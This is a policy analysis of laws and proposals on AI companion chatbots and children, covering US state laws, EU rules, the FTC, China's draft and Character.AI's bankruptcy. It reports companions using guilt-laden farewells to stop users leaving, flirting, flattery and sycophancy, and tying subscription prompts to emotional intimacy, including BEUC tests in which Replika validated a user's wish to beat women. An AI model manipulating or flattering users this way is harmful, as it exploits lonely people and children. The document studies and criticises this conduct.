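An independent auditor will have to describe the operator's safeguards, the testing behind them and any material departures from the law. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for a chatbot released after that date. Audits then follow every two years, with an extra one before any substantial modification that the operator, in its assessment, associates with increased risk to children.

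That last condition is a weakness because the update triggers no extra audit if the operator misses a problem in its assessment. The auditor also checks whether the operator has followed suitable policies, but does not have to measure whether children are becoming dependent.

Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit. ChatGPT and Gemini belong to companies far above that threshold, but many makers of dedicated companion apps are probably below it. General-purpose chatbots may therefore need audits years before products designed for relationships do.

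The operator need only publish a high-level summary of the audit results. It must send a fuller summary to the attorney general, who can request the complete report for cause but must keep it confidential. The June draft would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final law does not, although such data could help determine which features harm children.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. New York's maximum per violation is higher, but its law does not specify how to count violations.

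Families can sue in California but not under S9051B. The child must have suffered actual harm from a breach of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or prohibited conduct. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A family cannot sue merely because an operator skipped its risk assessment or audit.

### How the state laws compare

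*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 2026) compares laws from 12 states. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force when it was published, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. SB 1119 and S9051B have since brought the total to at least 14 laws in the same 12 states. JCOTS counts 16 laws signed in 2026 alone, probably because it defines chatbot laws more broadly.

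| Duty | States among the original 12 laws | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is talking to AI | All 12 | Some require one notice, others repeated or permanent ones |
| Detect suicidal users and refer them to help | All 12 | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation for repeated or severe signs |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island | Most require reasonable measures; Connecticut bars chatbots foreseeably capable of listed harms |
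| Estimate users' ages | Colorado and Georgia | Georgia's duty depends on the risk of access to sexual content |
| Avoid posing as a licensed professional | Several | Colorado includes lawyers and dietitians as well as health workers |

Of the two newer laws, New York's will, from January 2027, set much stricter rules for minors than most of the other laws do, and California's will require operators to either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

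The table also omits differences in coverage. Most of the laws apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as business tools. An operator might therefore owe a duty in Colorado for a product that Washington's law does not cover.

### Colorado's proposed rules

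A law that requires reasonable measures can leave much of the detail to regulators, as Colorado's HB 26-1263 does. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence or isolating minors from real-world support. The law doesn't require the state to define those measures, but the Colorado Attorney General's office chose to write rules to make operators' obligations clear, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

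The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have officials consider whether an operator regularly tests its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, whether the safeguards still work after updates, and whether the operator monitors complaints and fixes problems promptly. It lists six behaviours to test for:

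- suggesting that the chatbot is human
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between a minor and an adult
- encouraging a child to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults
- encouraging secrecy about the conversations
- presenting the chatbot as the child's main relationship, or as uniquely able to understand the child
- expressing loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the child talking

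This is much more specific than "reasonable measures", but the draft sets no acceptable failure rate. An operator that cut guilt-inducing farewells from 5% of replies to 1% still wouldn't know whether it had complied. The draft also refers to replies that "simulate" emotional dependence in one place and "stimulate" it in another. The second may be a slip, but it changes the meaning, because a chatbot simulates dependence by pretending to need the child and stimulates it by making the child need the chatbot.

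The draft treats a conversation as continuous even if the user pauses or switches characters, so adults couldn't avoid the three-hour disclosure by switching. Minors would instead see a permanent notice that the chatbot is AI, in type at least as large as any other on-screen text. Memory would be off by default, as in California, but a Colorado teenager could turn it on without involving a parent.

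The rules on rewards are less clear. Colorado's law prohibits giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. The draft counts login streaks as such rewards, although a streak that grows by one each day is predictable. The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has proposed a duty to look for dependence in individual users, which goes further than most of the American laws. The duty appears in draft measures on human-like interactive AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published on 27 December 2025. The final text may differ from the draft provisions described here.

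The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation. The draft would also bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or cause addiction.

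A pop-up would remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Unlike California's rule on breaks, this requirement would protect adults too. Companion services would also have to give users an easy way to exit and could not obstruct a user who asked to leave.

Providers would need a guardian's explicit consent to offer emotional companionship to minors, and would have to give minors a special mode that includes time limits. Guardians could receive safety alerts, block particular characters and prevent spending. Providers would also have to identify likely minors and switch them to this mode, and let adults appeal if they were wrongly identified.

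Checking each user for dependence targets the harm more precisely than a fixed reminder does, since one person may talk for three hours without difficulty while another may be unable to skip a day. But the provider would have to analyse users' most private conversations continuously, and it could use the same analysis to identify which users are easiest to keep.

### Objections from industry

TechNet argued that California was adding a second law before anyone knew whether SB 243 worked. It also objected to overlapping notices, suicide protocols and routes to court. The final version of SB 1119 removes some of the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties towards known minors, but operators must still comply with two suicide provisions. One detailed protocol could probably satisfy both.

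Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. The American Innovators Network, a startup group, said annual assessments and audits would burden startups disproportionately. Legislators responded by linking assessments to new releases and postponing audits for smaller operators. An operator can also cover comparable chatbots in one assessment, or reuse a sufficiently similar assessment from another jurisdiction. Small companies must still assess each substantial modification, which could be expensive for a startup that updates its chatbot often.

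TechNet also objected that the bill imposes the same time limits on a romantic companion and a study assistant, even though its risk assessments are meant to fit safeguards to each product. Legislators kept the limits. Fixed defaults have the advantage of protecting children when an operator underestimates the risks of its own product, and parents can relax them.

Business groups have raised similar concerns in Colorado. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, wants both flexible compliance standards and objective safety criteria, although providing one makes it harder to provide the other. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least 12 months to comply after the state publishes final rules. The department has offered to concentrate on "egregious and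 intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw notes that this offer isn't binding.

Companies have known their basic duties since May, so they could have started testing without the final rules. Crenshaw's complaint is more persuasive for details such as the size of a notice, because a company can't design the notice until the state settles them. Crenshaw also criticises the department for publishing no quantitative estimate of costs. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of a proposal's publication.

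### Objections from child advocates

Many child advocates think these laws are too weak. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Colorado parents object that "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible measures" leave too much to the companies. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, replies that feasibility depends only on what technology can do, not on cost. It also points to penalties of $20,000 per violation with no overall cap.

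The draft rules partly support Healthier Colorado's reply, because they count "choosing not to deploy" a chatbot as a possible safeguard. But the feasibility standard applies to sexual content. For emotional dependence, the law requires only reasonable measures, so the reply doesn't answer the parents' objection there.

In California, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Parent Collective wanted SB 1119 to adopt elements of New York's bill. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on programming companions to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Legislators added measures against companions expressing romantic interest, claiming special understanding or encouraging emotional reliance. The committee's summary of the June draft mentions none of these measures. Legislators did not ban simulated friendship, and they kept the reasonable-measures standard. The Center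 for AI and Digital Policy also asked for a ban on unpredictable rewards, but the final law does not include one.

New York's ban is easier to enforce against a single sentence such as "I missed you", because the attorney general does not have to examine how the operator tested its chatbot. California lets families bring their own lawsuits, but a family seeking damages must show that a breach of the law harmed the child. That may be hard to prove, and the settlement in Garcia left courts without a precedent.

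## Applying manipulation and consumer law to users of every age

Most of the rules described so far protect only users under 18. Consumer advocates, especially in Europe, think this age limit is a mistake because manipulating people for profit is wrong and works on adults too. They think the law should address the business model that rewards it.

Suppose a 62-year-old widower talks to a companion app every evening. When he says good night, the character says it will be lonely without him, and he usually stays another half hour. After two months, the character offers to become "more than friends" if he subscribes. He knows it is software, and it has never mentioned anything dangerous. Once he has proved his age, neither New York's S9051B nor California's Adam's Law protects him from the plea or the offer.

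### Why critics blame the business model

*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative and addictive design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement, and that it is possible because companies have more power and information than their users. For example, the company that runs the widower's companion can compare thousands of farewells to see which ones keep people talking, while he sees only his own conversation.

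Advertising could strengthen the incentive to keep users talking. In January 2026, OpenAI decided to introduce it on ChatGPT, which more than 100 million Europeans use. Goutbeek argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that this brings in the incentives that degraded social media, with risks that users and regulators will find much harder to detect. A company that sells advertising can earn more from each extra exchange, whereas longer conversations with subscribers raise its costs but not its subscription revenue.

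Banning advertising would remove only one of companies' motives for encouraging attachment. Subscriptions provide another, because a user who feels close to a character is less likely to cancel. Replika makes money from subscriptions and in-app purchases, and in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, nearly a third of its replies to goodbyes were manipulative.

### BEUC's tests of three chatbots

Sciences Po and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. The testers invented three vulnerable users, matched each with one chatbot, and held unscripted conversations of about 30 minutes.

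| Invented user | Chatbot | Relational and retention features | Response to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, who wants a girlfriend | Replika | Flirted and proposed dates while still in "friend" mode | Sent helplines for suicidal thoughts, but validated his feelings when he said he sometimes wanted to beat women |
| Maya, who wants advice on her mental health and an abusive relationship | A Character.AI "therapist" | Promised to keep her secrets; the company emailed her after she stopped using it | Named the abuse, but showed no more urgency when a child was at risk |
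| Anna, a minor | My AI | Sat at the top of her list of friends, but refused romance | Referred her to trusted adults and crisis services, though it sometimes ended conversations abruptly |

Replika came closest to the widower's case. It gave users points for every message, and more for longer and bolder ones, and required a subscription for romantic roles. Prompts to subscribe became more frequent as conversations grew more emotional or sexual. Sciences Po and BEUC conclude that Replika uses emotional intimacy to make money, although they credit it with the most effective safeguards on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors.

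Each invented user used only one chatbot, so the tests can't rank the products reliably. My AI may have refused romance because Anna was a child, and the testers didn't check how it would have treated Mark. The testers were also playing roles, so the results show what the chatbots did but not whether a lonely person would have become dependent on them.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It protects adults as well as children, but a regulator has to establish every element of the ban.

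| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | The widower's case |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The plea not to leave is arguably manipulative |
| They materially distort his behaviour by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision | Uncertain, because he may understand perfectly well what he is doing |
| He makes a decision he would not otherwise have made | Likely, if he leaves sooner after a neutral farewell |
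| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Doubtful, if all he loses is half an hour of sleep |

Sciences Po and BEUC read the European Commission's guidelines to mean that "purposefully" refers to the product's intended use, not the developer's state of mind. On that reading, an operator couldn't avoid liability simply because automated training had produced the plea.

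The last element, significant harm, is the hardest to prove. The summary of their report suggests that the term often excludes psychological harm, but their fuller analysis concludes that Article 5 can cover it. In the guidelines' examples, whether a companion is lawful appears to depend on whether it causes dependence that could lead someone to harm themselves or others. Sciences Po and BEUC object that this permits manipulation below that threshold, and want psychological harm to count even when it isn't linked to physical injury. However, a company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, which is a reason to reserve it for serious cases.

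Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness and grief do not qualify on their own. Roeingh observes that the Act's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind. The proposed KIDS Act does address these relationships, but only for products that minors can access.

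### EU consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a lower threshold, since it does not require proof of significant harm. It prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase or service that they would not otherwise have taken. Sciences Po and BEUC think claims such as "AI that feels alive", which Character.AI once used in its advertising, may break the directive. They consider the directive much weaker against manipulation built into a product's design, partly because it assumes an average consumer who is reasonably informed and makes rational choices.

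On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act, which it announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). Unlike a directive, the Act would apply directly in every member state. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act would expressly treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so the widower would make one each time he kept using his companion.

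Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would come with a blacklist of designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread breaches.

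A companion app has an online interface, so its operator would have to comply with Article 10. It is less clear whether the interface includes what the model writes. A hidden cancel button is obviously part of it, but an operator could argue that "I'll be lonely without you" is the content of the service. If courts accepted this argument, Article 10 would leave out much of what distinguishes companions from other apps.

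The proposal's test for vulnerability is broader than the AI Act's. It would include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, wording that the 2005 directive already uses for aggressive practices. A recent bereavement might qualify, though ordinary loneliness may not.

The Act would also regulate addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of EU legislation before this proposal and the KIDS Act. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users would be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had asked for a stronger rule in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), under which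 features that encourage people to spend time or money would be off by default.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an EDRi adviser, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much for users to do. This is a serious weakness for companions, because someone enjoying a character's attention has little reason to look for the setting that reduces it. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the Act would apply only a year after entering into force.

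### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices whatever the user's age. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

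A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist could well be deceptive. A character's plea is harder to call deceptive when the user knows the character is software, because it may not mislead the user about anything. The plea could still be unfair, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Financial harm is a much easier basis for a case. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons to trick players into purchases. A complaint about an unwanted Replika subscription would resemble that case more closely than a complaint about being drawn into a longer conversation.

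In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, sending orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm and use personal information. The answers could show whether companies choose relational features because those features keep people using the product longer, which outsiders can rarely find out. But the inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, and the FTC did not send an order to Replika's maker.

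The FTC sent the orders under its power to study an industry, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking. Such studies can take years. In December 2020, the agency ordered social media and video companies to provide similar information, and it published its report in September 2024.

Advocacy groups have also asked the FTC to act against specific companies. In January 2025, three groups, including the Tech Justice Law Project, complained that Replika used deceptive marketing and a design that encouraged emotional dependence. That June, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. These complaints are allegations, and the FTC does not have to rule on them.

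### Data protection and the Replika fine

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. It generally needs explicit consent to use sensitive information, such as details of someone's health, sex life or beliefs. People tell companions all of these things. According to Sciences Po and BEUC, Replika's privacy policy treats users as having consented when they share sensitive information. Telling a character about one's depression seems unlikely to count as explicit consent.

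Snap's policy shows how a relational design can mislead people about who uses their messages. The company says it does not use private messages between two people, but it does use conversations with My AI to improve its models and target advertising. My AI appears in the same list as the user's friends, and the chat does not explain that its messages are treated differently.

In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine on Luka, the company behind Replika. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not verify ages properly. The fine shows that regulators can act against a companion app without proving that it manipulated or harmed anyone. But Luka could correct all three faults without changing Replika's flirting, rewards or sales prompts.

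### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell its assets, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included accounts in which people had confided in the company's chatbots, which played friends, therapists and lovers.

American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break the company's own privacy policy. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to appoint an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court on the sale. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for one, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company replied that its policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider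 an ombudsman but did not require one. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set for handling user data.

In mid-November, a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million for Character.AI's app and user data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal needed a court order to transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They said the data included chat histories from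 more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction with a bid that Character.AI values at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the platform and receive the chat histories so that users can keep their characters. As of 5 December, the sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

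The company also says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data, but this can protect only the minors it has identified. Sciences Po and BEUC's testers got past its age limit by clearing their browser data and declaring an older age with the same email address. A teenager who did this could have their chats transferred along with those of adults.

Many users may want the sale to go through, because otherwise they could lose a character they care about. This weakens their position, since they can keep the relationship only by letting a company they did not choose hold what they confided. Limits on what a chatbot may mention would not help much, because an operator could apparently obey New York's twelve-hour rule for years and still have the chats to sell. Requiring operators to delete chats would leave less to sell, but would also erase the history that users value.

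### Limits on advertising and a broader duty to users

Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses sensitive data, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. An operator could not use the widower's depression to choose an advertisement for him, but loneliness is not sensitive data in itself. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed article does not include that ban.

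Lawmakers could go further and ban advertising in emotional conversations. Operators would then have to detect which conversations were emotional, which could be difficult. For example, a man discussing his late wife's recipes might be grieving, or he might only want to buy cookware. Banning all advertising in AI companions would be simpler, but it would not cover people who confide in general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT.

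A duty of care would require operators to avoid foreseeable harm to users, whatever technique caused it. EDRi proposes a related "structural fairness duty" and would also presume a design unfair if it removes the cues that prompt people to stop or profiles their emotions. The company would then have to defend the feature with its own test results, instead of a regulator having to prove harm from outside the company.

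### Ratings and recalls

Independent ratings would show buyers how companions perform, as crash-test ratings do for cars, without restricting what companies sell. Testers could run the same simulated users on every companion and publish how often each one discouraged users from leaving or missed a crisis. Unlike BEUC's tests, this would allow a fair comparison. But testers would have to repeat the work often, because a rating would go out of date whenever an operator updated its model.

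Ratings also depend on buyers wanting what the testers measure. Car buyers want protection in a crash, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that gave them worse advice. Some people might choose a companion because it was rated as clingy. Ratings would probably be more useful to parents, or to app stores deciding what to promote.

Gaia Bernstein's plan for Brookings would require companies to prove that their companions are safe before releasing them. It would also let regulators recall existing companions until the companies had made them safe. She argues that proposals to ban companions for children amount to recalls, because a company could return with a safer design. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and she expects the threat of a compulsory one to make companies test more carefully.

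Bernstein also wants regulators to consider a product's effects rather than its stated purpose. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use, so a companion marketed as a friend avoids scrutiny even if it affects people's health. Considering effects would close this loophole. An approval process would be difficult to run, though, because detecting harm that takes months to appear requires a trial lasting months, during which operators may change their models several times.

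Recalls can also harm companion users in a way that they don't harm car owners, because a companion with a different manner may seem like a different person. In February 2023, many Replika users grieved when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. A regulator could reduce this harm by ordering changes to notifications or sales prompts first, since neither is part of the character.

### Whether adults may choose simulated company

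Defenders of AI companions reply that adults are entitled to choose them. People cry over novels and play dating games without anyone thinking they need protection. The widower may prefer an hour with a character to an hour of television, and he may have few other people to talk to. Sciences Po and BEUC doubt that someone in distress, or subject to constant manipulation, can give valid consent to how a companion uses their data. As a general rule, that would go too far, because the law normally lets grieving adults sell houses and remarry.

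This is a strong argument against banning companions for adults, but a weaker one against rules on manipulation, because choosing a companion does not mean choosing everything it does. The widower wanted someone to talk to in the evenings, but he did not ask the character to make leaving harder or to wait until he was attached before charging for affection.

The two are harder to separate when someone wants the manipulative behaviour. A person who creates a jealous lover may expect it to object to a goodbye, and banning all such objections would spoil the fiction. Lawmakers could require clingy behaviour to be off unless an adult switches it on, and forbid sales offers that depend on it. The widower could still choose a character that begs him to stay, but the operator could not make that choice for him or charge him to keep the character's affection.

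## Relying on parents, disclosure and company standards

Opponents of broad mandates would let families make most decisions about relational and retention features, with help from parental controls and companies' own standards. If adults may choose simulated companionship for themselves, parents could arguably choose it for their children.

They point out that most young people use chatbots in ordinary ways. In Pew's survey, only 12% of American teenagers had used one for emotional support or advice, so a law that changes how every chatbot talks to every minor would mostly affect teenagers who use them for other things. Some of those who do confide in chatbots may benefit, and companions have reduced loneliness in some trials. Chatbots are also available when no adult is. Ambrose notes that a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and that some teenagers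 want to ask about sexuality or illness without going to their parents first.

Families also differ. Suppose a shy 16-year-old rehearses difficult conversations with a character that remembers how the last rehearsal went. A 12-year-old uses the same app until 2 a.m. and is too tired for school. New York's law would stop the chatbot from using either child's personal history. Parents could instead leave memory on for the 16-year-old and take the app away from the 12-year-old. But the 12-year-old's parents would have to know about the late nights, and the French survey suggests that parents underestimate how much their children use AI.

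### ITIF's alternative to broad mandates

Ambrose's report for ITIF, from August 2026, makes this case in detail. It opposes most mandates but not all of them.

| Measure | Ambrose's position |
|---|---|
| Crisis referrals for suicidal users | Require them |
| Labels on sponsored content in replies | Require them |
| Rewards for frequent or long use | Require controls that let parents limit them |
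| Sycophantic replies | Let parents restrict them, but don't ban them |
| Time limits | Let parents set them, with no legal cap |
| Warning labels and break reminders | Don't require them |
| Age checks | Let parents mark a device as a child's instead of checking every user |

Ambrose accepts that some features manipulate children into spending more time or money than they intended. One of the report's examples is a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user misses a day. Colorado bans rewards at unpredictable intervals, but Ambrose would rather require controls that parents can adjust, because a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. That is a good argument for letting parents control memory, but a poor one for letting them decide whether a companion acts hurt, since it is hard to think of a child who would benefit from that. Parents who have never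 seen the companion act this way also have no reason to look for the setting.

Ambrose points out that users prefer sycophantic models, citing experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Those experiments also found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise, so the preference is weak evidence that the replies are good for them. Ambrose argues more persuasively that sycophancy is hard to define, since one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them sycophantic. California's final wording avoids part of this problem by covering only excessive praise or flattery.

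ITIF used to favour disclosure more. In May 2025, its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* called clear disclosures and action on reward systems "much more reasonable approaches" than bans. Ambrose now considers disclosures mostly ineffective because users click past them, and would teach children in advance that AI has no emotions. With little role left for disclosure, ITIF's alternative depends more heavily on parents.

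### The CHATBOT Act

Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act on 28 April 2026 to make parental controls a federal requirement (U.S. Senate, *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act*, 2026). As introduced, it would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account" that a parent controls. A teenager would need a parent's verifiable consent to open any account, and the parent could decide whether to make it a family account.

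A parent with a family account could limit the child's time and switch off rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages from the chatbot. The parent could also read a full record of the conversations and set how long the chatbot may use what the child has told it. Every setting would start at its most protective level. Companies could not use minors' personal data to target advertising at them.

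These controls would cover most retention features outside the conversation. By default, a companion could not start a conversation with "Thinking of you. How did the test go?" But the same setting would not stop it from saying "You're leaving already?", because that responds to the child's goodbye. None of the controls deals with flattery or professed feelings.

The introduced text has other gaps. It covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so it may exclude chatbots embedded in social media, such as Snapchat's My AI. If a parent consents but does not create a family account, the company must keep most of the teenager's settings at the strictest level, but this requirement does not cover memory. The text also does not define the strictest time limit, so a company would have to decide whether it means two hours a day or ten minutes.

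The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act and sent it to the full Senate, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The vote was probably on 5 August 2026, when the committee voted on a related bill, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The committee's summary states that the bill also requires reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide.

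Some opponents of broad mandates also object to the CHATBOT Act. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would impose a single style of supervision on families who want different ones. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* adds that the bill would freeze product design as it stood when the bill became law.

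EFF is mainly concerned that the record of conversations could attract hackers or litigants in a family dispute. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes this worry more concrete because users' chats became an asset to sell. The bill says companies need not check users' ages, but EFF expects that they will check everyone's anyway, because a company could be liable if it should have known that a user was a minor.

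The objection to full transcripts is strongest for older teenagers. A 16-year-old whose father is violent may not ask a chatbot what to do if she knows he can read every message. Alerts for serious danger would be less intrusive, but they would help only if they arrived and went to a parent who was not causing the danger.

### What companies now do for teenagers

OpenAI already offers parents some of the controls in the CHATBOT Act. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it announced a version of ChatGPT that it applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. This version adds prompts, filters and settings to the ordinary ChatGPT rather than using a separate model.

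With teenagers, ChatGPT is supposed to follow the Under-18 Principles in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI's Lauren Jonas told The Next Web that it also should not call itself a friend (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*). These principles cover much of what New York prohibits, but the attorney general can't fine OpenAI for breaking its own principles.

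| Feature | Default for a teenager | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Professed feelings and claims of friendship | The Under-18 Principles discourage them | OpenAI, through training and prompts |
| Romantic or violent role-play | Restricted | A linked parent can lift some restrictions; the teenager can't |
| Warmth and enthusiasm | Standard tone | The teenager can increase both |
| Persistent memory | On | A linked parent can turn it off |
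| Long sessions | Occasional break reminders | OpenAI decides when they appear |
| Use at night | No fixed limit | A parent or teenager can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable |
| Safety alerts to parents | None unless the accounts are linked | The teenager can unlink, but OpenAI tells the parent |

Many of the parental controls date from September 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens* reports that parents with linked accounts can also turn off voice mode and keep their child's chats out of model training.

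In Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, calls leaving memory on by default "a major gap in safety". OpenAI will have to change this default for most Californian teenagers when Adam's Law takes full effect in July 2027. Oddly, the tone settings also let a teenager make ChatGPT "friendly" and turn up its warmth, although OpenAI does not want it to seem like a friend. Torney and Radesky suggest in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a warm voice may affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model says about its own nature.

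Other companies rely more on controlling access. Meta lets teenagers use its AI characters only if a parent approves, according to Ambrose, though this rule does not appear to cover its general assistant. Since 2025, Google has let parents use Family Link, its tool for supervising children's accounts, to decide whether a child under 13 can use Gemini. The setting does not change how Gemini talks to the child. Character.AI has removed open-ended chat for minors, and Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use Claude at all.

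### How many parents use the controls

The number of families that have linked their ChatGPT accounts is not public. Torney and Radesky, who work on child safety at the Youth AI Safety Institute, listed it among the facts they wanted from OpenAI. They also argue, based on experience with social media, that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand them or don't use them.

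Snapchat offers a rough comparison. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that the app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The share could be higher for ChatGPT, because parents may worry more about chatbots than about Snapchat and OpenAI has promoted its controls heavily.

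Even if the share of teenagers with a linked parent were ten times higher, four in five would still have none. For teenagers without one, the protection parental controls offer depends on the default settings. California and the CHATBOT Act both start teenagers on protective settings that they mostly can't relax alone. ChatGPT for Teens does so for sensitive content but not for memory. The CHATBOT Act would also require a parent's consent before a teenager can open an account. This would make parents act once, but they could consent without ever looking at the settings.

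### Tests of parental alerts

Parents who do link their accounts may expect an alert if their child mentions suicide. Common Sense Media tested these alerts in November 2025 and found that they took 24 hours or longer to arrive, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

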